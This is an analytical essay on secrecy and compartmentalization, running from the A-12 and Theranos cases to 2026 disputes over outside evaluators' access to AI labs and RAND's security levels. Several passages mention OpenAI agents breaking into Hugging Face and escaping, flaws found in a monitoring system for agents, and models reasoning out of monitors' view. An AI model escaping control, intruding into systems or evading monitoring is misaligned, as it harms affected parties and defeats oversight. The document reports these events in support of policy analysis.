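In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft that would fly from carriers. The contract had a target price of about $4.4 billion and a ceiling of about $4.8 billion, and the companies would pay any costs above the ceiling. The A-12 was a special access program, so only people who had been granted access to it could see its cost reports.

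In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that he would keep the A-12 but buy fewer of them. About five weeks later the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be late and that they could not absorb the overrun. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, before any A-12 had flown, complaining that "no one could tell me how much the program was going to cost".

Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led the Navy's inquiry and reported in November 1990 that the companies' own cost reports had shown the trouble well before Cheney spoke. A Navy cost analyst had worked out a range of likely final costs, and the program manager relied on figures near the bottom of it. An analyst on the Pentagon acquisition chief's staff had also predicted an overrun, but Cheney did not hear of the prediction in time.

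These forecasts required no knowledge of stealth. Suppose a quarter of the work on a $4 billion contract is done, and it has cost $1.2 billion instead of the planned $1 billion. If the rest overruns at the same rate, the total will be $4.8 billion. A manager who assumes the remaining work will go exactly to plan will report $4.2 billion. Pentagon analysts had found from several hundred earlier contracts that a project over budget at this stage almost never recovers.

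On an ordinary aircraft program of this size, cost specialists in several offices would have seen the monthly totals and could have done the same calculation. On the A-12, each specialist first had to be granted access to the program, so few people could contradict the program manager. The Navy could have shown the totals to many more specialists without revealing much about the aircraft.

Beach blamed optimism and the pressure on managers to protect the program more than secrecy, and called the reluctance to pass on bad news an "abiding cultural problem" that went beyond the Navy. The evidence mostly supports him, since two analysts with access made the right forecast and their superiors discounted it. More reviewers would have made the warning harder to ignore, but the aircraft would still have been far too heavy and its fixed price too low. Northrop, which was already building the B-2,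 had refused to bid on those terms.

Secrecy between programs may have done more damage. The companies argued in court that the government had withheld stealth know-how that it had gained on other projects and that they needed to build the A-12. Outsiders can't judge this claim, because in 2011 the Supreme Court accepted that judges could not try it without exposing military secrets. The companies settled in 2014 by giving the government about $400 million in aircraft and credits.

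### How few members of Congress hear

The Pentagon has to tell only the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee about a waived program. The House and Senate each have two such committees, one for armed services and one for appropriations. That makes eight people, or up to 12 counting the leaders of the two defense appropriations subcommittees separately, so at most about 2 percent of Congress's 535 voting members can object.

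They may also be unable to get advice. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a White House briefing on a secret surveillance program, under similar limits for intelligence matters. He then sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy as a record of his objection.

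Giving access to one or two good specialists on members' staff would help more than giving it to more members. The committees were not denied access to the A-12 program, but they still got wrong information because Cheney had been given it too.

### Theranos

Theranos claimed it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed Theranos in 2015, wrote in *Bad Blood* that the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, kept the chemists and engineers apart, so that few people besides her could see how the whole system performed. The company ran its Edison device in a different room from the commercial machines it used for most tests. According to Carreyrou, managers ordered staff not to enter or leave the Edison room while a state inspector was in the building.

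Testimony at Holmes's trial in 2021 supports only part of this account. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker, told jurors that the Edisons often failed their quality checks. Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director, said he had repeatedly complained to managers about unreliable results. The staff who ran the tests could therefore see that something was wrong, and so could Holmes, although separation may well have kept engineers from learning how badly their device did on patients' blood.

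Secrecy at Theranos worked better against outsiders than against employees. Elizabeth Holmes testified that she had not told Walgreens, which offered the tests in its stores, that Theranos had modified other companies' machines, because her lawyers had advised her to protect the modifications as trade secrets. Kingshuk Das, who became laboratory director after the scandal broke, testified that test results from the company's Edison machines had shown a prostate protein in women's blood. Holmes suggested that a rare breast cancer might explain this. The company eventually voided tens of thousands of results.

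Erika Cheung complained inside Theranos and then quit. In 2015, after the company's lawyers sent her a threatening letter, she wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy. In January 2022 a jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

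### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its models' architectures to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. The company told the Journal that Signal was not approved, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

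OpenAI's research leaders said in a statement on October 9 that the three safety researchers the company had fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that anyone had lost a job for raising safety concerns. Financial Express reproduced the statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

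The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI orally gave him one reason for firing him, the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that OpenAI had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang said that the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked it to remove her access nearly a year before. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to reporters.

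Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Using disappearing messages may be ordinary caution, as Korbak says, but it also destroyed a record that could have cleared the researchers or proved the company right.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues "are afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that if conduct that was normal last month can now end a career, everyone has to guess what is allowed. The three are in a dispute with the company, and nobody has surveyed the staff. Their account is plausible even if OpenAI was right to fire them, since employees who don't know which act the company punished will avoid anything resembling what the three did.

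A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned its board about Chinese spying, and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the document at issue was a set of safety ideas he had sent to three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. In both disputes, the sides disagreed about what counted as sensitive, and a written rule could have settled much of that beforehand.

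The subject of the 2026 dispute made such a rule especially hard to write. Current models write out much of their reasoning, and staff read it to catch misbehavior. The three researchers feared that new architectures would let models reason while writing less of it down, and Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build them. Architecture is also one of a lab's most valuable secrets, so the safety concern involved largely the same information as the trade secret.

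### What outside reviewers can see

On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic, which had made the promise first, announced its terms on October 15. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about some topics, including model architectures.

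The exclusion protects a secret small enough to carry away easily, but it also covers the subject of the OpenAI dispute. METR can test whether a model's written reasoning still reveals what the model is doing, but without seeing the design it may not be able to judge whether the next model's reasoning will reveal less.

OpenAI had meanwhile run a trial with METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofit where Greenblatt then worked. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and together they found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

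On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. The terms differ most in who controls publication:

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Limits on access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR, announced October 2026 | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of architecture | No veto; Anthropic can redact only narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it agrees |
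| OpenAI trial with METR and Redwood, July 21 to August 11, 2026 | Two people | Escorts on site and OpenAI devices that stayed there | OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions |
| OpenAI with Apollo, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | Selected models and records; OpenAI chooses which staff they question | OpenAI can redact confidential material but not merely unfavorable findings, and Apollo can explain the effect |

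The right to describe a redaction matters because readers can discount a conclusion if they know the reviewer thinks the missing information was important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Any reviewer could include a similar statement.

Apollo also agreed to an unusual limit on publishing what employees tell it. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This keeps rumors out of print but makes it harder to report problems that were never written down, for which employees are the best source. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of reviewers but noted that they have no access to Slack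 and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the reviewers had the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused. Apollo has not yet reported, so it is too early to say whether the limits will keep it from reaching a conclusion.

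Legal powers do not guarantee access either. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed the same day as OpenAI's announcement, alleges that the company answered subpoenas about its agents' escapes with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state and will continue to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

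### Cleared inspectors

Every compartment should have at least one reader who does not work for the project's manager. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The board would receive the full report and the public a redacted one. A lab could use this approach for architectures instead of excluding them from review. Two named reviewers would read the design in a locked room and report only whether it makes the model harder to monitor.

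Inspectors are also a security risk. Reuters found that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, and METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. In the earlier example of a lab with 20 closed projects, two inspectors who can open everything would add an expected loss of 0.4 projects a year. If each can open only the project under review, the added loss falls to 0.02. But then neither can compare two projects, so the lab may want to allow that for a few weeks at a time.

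### Reporting from inside a compartment

An employee inside a compartment can't describe a problem to an ordinary complaints office without revealing the secret. For this reason, the Pentagon's special access rules have long directed staff to report fraud through a cleared channel rather than a public hotline. An AI lab can create a similar channel by giving one person outside the project's chain of command, such as a lawyer who reports to the board, access to the compartment before anyone has a complaint.

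Anonymity offers almost no protection in a team of six, because the manager can guess who spoke. An outside reviewer can protect people better by interviewing all six every few months, so that meeting the reviewer doesn't single anyone out.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects those staff if they report serious dangers to the state attorney general or federal authorities. It does not list nonprofit evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients, so whether staff may talk to one depends on their employer's rules.

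### Written rules for speaking to auditors

Korbak has asked companies to write such rules. They should at least cover:

- which subjects staff may discuss without asking, and which few need approval;
- who gives approval, and how quickly;
- which messaging system to use, and how long it keeps messages;
- what happens to someone who makes an honest mistake.

The auditor should be able to see everything not on the restricted list. This reverses the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for computer access, but it applies only to a few vetted people who have signed agreements. The auditor, or a lawyer outside the project, should hold the messages. Employees will say less if their own managers can read them, and if nobody keeps them, the next dispute will end as OpenAI's did.

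### Expiry dates

At each compartment's quarterly review, the manager should have to explain to someone who does not benefit from the secrecy why it is still needed. That person can also ask when an outsider last examined the work. If no outsider ever has, the secrecy may still be justified, but an outsider should review the work before the compartment is renewed.

Redactions should also have end dates. A company has good reason to hide a weakness that an attacker could still use, but once an outsider has confirmed the fix, the reviewers should be free to publish what they found. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness they found that affected its live safeguards, though the two groups had not verified the fixes.

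## Choosing a level of separation for an AI lab

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers saw the alleged bugging of an OpenAI conference room as a sign that AI companies need tighter controls on what their staff can access. These controls could range from a manager sharing fewer documents to a guarded building with no internet connection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the steps between those two in their RAND study of algorithmic insights.

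### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

The study defines five insight security levels (ISLs). Each is a list of measures that should stop one class of attacker. The researchers classify attackers by how many people, how much time and how much money they can put into a single operation:

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of what changes for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A second proof of identity at sign-in |
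| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments, no personal devices, no USB drives |
| ISL4 | Ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys, travel rules, searches on leaving secure rooms |
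| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, security clearances, no remote work, perhaps housing on site |

Insiders share a row with criminal groups because stopping them takes about the same investment, even though an insider may have no budget. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The researchers think a lab at ISL4 would probably stop most ordinary state operations. They consider it only plausible that a lab at ISL5 could stop most top-priority ones.

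Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a lab would probably have to do to protect a given secret from a given attacker. They don't recommend a level of separation, and leave the lab to decide which secrets deserve that protection.

Their experts rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including using an exposed password, tricking an employee, and tampering with open-source software that the lab uses. Such attacks succeed mainly because of the lab's own mistakes. A lab that builds elaborate compartments before fixing those mistakes will still be open to the easiest attacks.

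### One researcher's question at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow a single question through each level of separation. Dr. Chen works on the data team of an invented company. Another team has found a training recipe that reaches a given level of performance with much less computing than competitors use. To decide which data to prioritize next, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

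With no separation between teams, Dr. Chen asks a colleague for the recipe on Slack. The colleague pastes all of it into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. An intruder who gets into any of those accounts or her laptop gets a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. At ISL1, the company logs its chat and protects its sign-in, but any employee can still open the other team's repository, so Dr. Chen reads the recipe there.

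At ISL2 she can't open the repository. She asks her manager, who asks the training team's leader, who sends back a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. How much she learns depends on the judgment of the people in between. An intruder who gets into her account can see the summary and her own team's files, but not the recipe.

At ISL3, each team's work is a compartment with a code name that reveals nothing about it, such as ALPINE for the recipe and SUMMIT for the data. Members sign a nondisclosure agreement specific to their compartment. If someone in ALPINE sends SUMMIT a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, it goes through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert if nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. A spy who asked several compartments for material would create a pattern of alerts.

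At ISL4, two people in ALPINE must approve the transfer. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. The system puts a unique mark in Dr. Chen's copy, so the lab could trace the copy to her if it turned up at a competitor. The system also restricts where she can send anything she writes based on that copy.

At ISL5 the teams work in separate shielded buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are allowed to know that it exists but not to see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary and a security officer reviews it. Staff then hand over the summary on a removable drive at a fixed place, under a two-person rule.

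The example is more informative about the intruder than about Dr. Chen. At ISL2 she loses most of what she could learn, because she can no longer see the recipe or notice a mistake in it. The levels after that mostly add delay. The researchers don't consider whether the summary answers her question. If she needs four rounds of questions and each transfer takes three working days, an afternoon's conversation takes 12 working days. Somebody in ALPINE also has to write each summary.

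### Where the experts agreed and split

The levels are based on expert judgment. RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 participants, ten in person and ten who contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts. Participants judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which measures would stop them.

Most participants came from security. Four were security engineers, four led security organizations, and three specialized in spying through people. The study lists one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. It is therefore better evidence about how thieves work than about how the measures would affect a research team.

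The experts broadly agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, on the need for compartments, and on insiders and human spies as primary risks. They disagreed about physical protection. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against a state.

The most controversial measures were those that would slow research and hurt collaboration. People who wanted strict security and people who worried about these effects generally accepted each other's concerns, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets justified the measures. Workshop participants can't settle that for labs in general, because the answer depends on how much a lab would lose from a theft and how likely a theft is.

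### RAND's earlier levels for weights

The insight levels build on the weight levels set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed about 30 experts, who also disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the third level would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab can't secure weights unless it cuts the number to the low tens. Others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's researchers thought a lab could ease much of this conflict by letting staff use the model only through restricted software that makes copying difficult. The nearest equivalent for a training recipe is Dr. Chen's sanitized summary, which leaves out much of what she might have used.

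In RAND's earlier study, the attackers at the second level do not include insiders, although insiders are one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. A lab that stops at ISL2 therefore can't assume it is safe from an employee bribed by a competitor. The study also judged in 2024 that the fifth level for weights was not yet possible, partly because some of the required equipment did not exist. ISL5 includes that level's measures, so a company that claimed to have reached ISL5 would need to explain what had changed.

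### A break-even calculation

The figures in this calculation are assumptions, not estimates for any real lab. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, secrets worth $2 billion and a yearly research budget of $10 billion. If each employee has a 0.02 percent chance per year of stealing everything they can open, the lab should expect one theft every five years.

If everyone can see everything, the expected yearly loss is 1,000 × 0.0002 × $2 billion, or $400 million. If the lab instead divides its people and secrets equally among ten compartments, a thief gets $200 million worth of secrets, and the expected loss falls to $40 million a year.

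The walls save $360 million a year, which is 3.6 percent of the research budget. If the lab values its research at cost, the walls are worthwhile only if they reduce output by less than 3.6 percent. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that is about 86 minutes a week. A researcher who waits for permission or rewrites code that already exists in another compartment could easily lose that much time.

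Changing the arrangement changes the threshold:

| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss | Saving over open access | Break-even cost in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal compartments | $200 million | $200 million | 2.0% |
| Ten compartments, one membership each | $40 million | $360 million | 3.6% |
| Ten compartments, three memberships each | $120 million | $280 million | 2.8% |
| Ten compartments, 100 of the 1,000 staff see everything | $76 million | $324 million | 3.2% |
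| Twenty compartments, one membership each | $20 million | $380 million | 3.8% |

Splitting a lab into two compartments gives more than half the savings of splitting it into ten. Going from ten compartments to twenty saves only another $20 million a year, which is worth about five minutes of each person's week. The change would probably cost more than that, because most researchers would find more of the work they rely on in other compartments.

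If researchers need access to three compartments each instead of one, the expected loss triples. In that case the boundaries between compartments are probably in the wrong places, and the lab could work out where to move them by logging which teams ask each other questions.

In the fourth row, 100 administrators can see everything. They make up a tenth of the staff but account for $40 million of the $76 million loss, even though the calculation gives them the same chance of stealing as everyone else. Cutting their number to ten would reduce the total loss to just under $44 million without separating researchers any further.

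The lab may do better with one small compartment than with ten equal ones, because its secrets are unlikely to be equally valuable. Suppose a few techniques account for half of the $2 billion, and only 50 people need them. If the lab restricts those techniques to those 50 people and leaves everything else open, the expected loss is $210 million. This saves $190 million, more than half of what ten compartments would save, and the other 950 people lose access only to the restricted techniques.

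### How the theft rate changes the answer

The chance of theft is the least certain number in the calculation, and it matters most. At a tenth of the assumed rate, the break-even loss of output falls to 0.36 percent, and hardly any separation between colleagues would be worthwhile. At ten times the assumed rate, it rises to 36 percent, which would justify very disruptive security.

The second figure is too high if the thieves all take the same secrets to the same rival. At the higher rate the lab should expect two thefts a year, and the calculation counts each as a new loss. Counting only the first theft of each secret in a year lowers the break-even cost to about 14 percent. At the original rate, the same correction lowers it only from 3.6 to 3.2 percent.

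Someone who believes that foreign agencies are recruiting inside AI labs will therefore reach a different answer from someone who worries mainly about disgruntled employees, even if they agree about everything else. The public evidence is too limited to show which is right. A lab should run the calculation at several rates and see whether its decision changes.

### What the calculation leaves out

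**Secrets that are worth more together.** The calculation assumes that a tenth of the secrets is worth a tenth of the total. If techniques multiply each other's effects, as Anthropic's compute multipliers do, the tenth in one compartment may be worth much less. This strengthens the case for separation only a little. Open access costs $400 million a year, so even perfect separation could not justify losing more than 4 percent of output.

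**Remote intruders.** Suppose outsiders also have a 5 percent chance each year of taking over one ordinary account. That adds $100 million to the expected loss in an open lab but only $10 million with ten compartments, which raises the break-even cost from 3.6 to 4.5 percent. These figures assume the intruder stays in that account. An intruder who moves from it to an administrator's account gets everything, so the compartments don't reduce the loss.

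Compartments can expose a thief by making him ask for access, but they can also hide him from colleagues who might have noticed him. The calculation leaves out both effects.

**Morale and recruitment.** If $1 billion of the $10 billion budget goes to pay, and researchers want 10 percent more to work in compartments, the lab would spend an extra $100 million a year, more than a quarter of the $360 million that compartments save. Stern found that biologists accepted less pay for permission to publish, which makes such a premium believable, although he did not study internal compartments.

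Some drawbacks are harder to measure in money. According to a LessWrong post, *implications of the ai security gap*, researchers in a very secure lab would have fewer people to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams. They might also be unable to export large amounts of data from an experiment, in case it revealed too much about the weights. This would particularly hurt interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. They could also make only limited use of the newest models in their own work. The post is one person's forecast, but this last limit would be serious for any lab that relies on its own models to write and test code.

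A lab racing for customers or investors might also reasonably count a week's delay as costing several times what it spent that week. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters article carried by NDTV, raised the possibility that extra layers of security could complicate the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic plan.

**Harm to other people.** The $2 billion is what the secrets are worth to the lab. If a stolen technique helped someone build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on others, so a government might want stricter separation than the lab would choose for itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the spread of some techniques could also do good, for example by improving medical reasoning. A single figure for all of a lab's secrets doesn't distinguish the harmful techniques from the beneficial ones.

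### A sequence for deciding

The calculation gives a lab a way to test a proposal, but it can't choose the attacker or say which secrets matter. A sensible order of work is:

1. **List the secrets, the people who need each one, and how long each will stay valuable.** Some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks, and a formal compartment might take longer than that to set up.
2. **Choose an attacker for each kind of secret.** The choice can differ between weights and insights. A lab can also single out one category of insight, as Anthropic does when it keeps model architectures from METR's evaluators.
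3. **Bring the whole lab to ISL2.** Many of its measures cost little, and most of the experts agreed on them. Cut the number of accounts that can see everything at the same time.
4. **Put the few most valuable techniques in formal compartments, at ISL3.** Record how long people wait for access and ask what they gave up on. Then compare that cost with the break-even figure, using the lab's own numbers.
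5. **Go to ISL4 or ISL5 only for secrets that a state would make a serious effort to steal.** At those levels the lab becomes a different kind of workplace, and it may need the government's help with vetting and facilities.

RAND's 2024 study recommends finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, because a strong defense against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. It makes an exception for measures that take so long that a lab may have to start them while still working on the lower levels.

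Preparing buildings, staff and suppliers takes the most time. Isolated facilities require specialized construction and accreditation, which together can take years. A lab must also set up background checks and a program to detect insider threats, and at ISL5 its staff need security clearances or an equivalent. It must check where its hardware comes from and, for ISL5, find separate suppliers for its most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any lab that might need ISL3 or higher within several years to start preparing in all three areas now. Much of the work on buildings and suppliers can go ahead before the lab restricts any researcher's access, so starting early requires money but does little to slow research.
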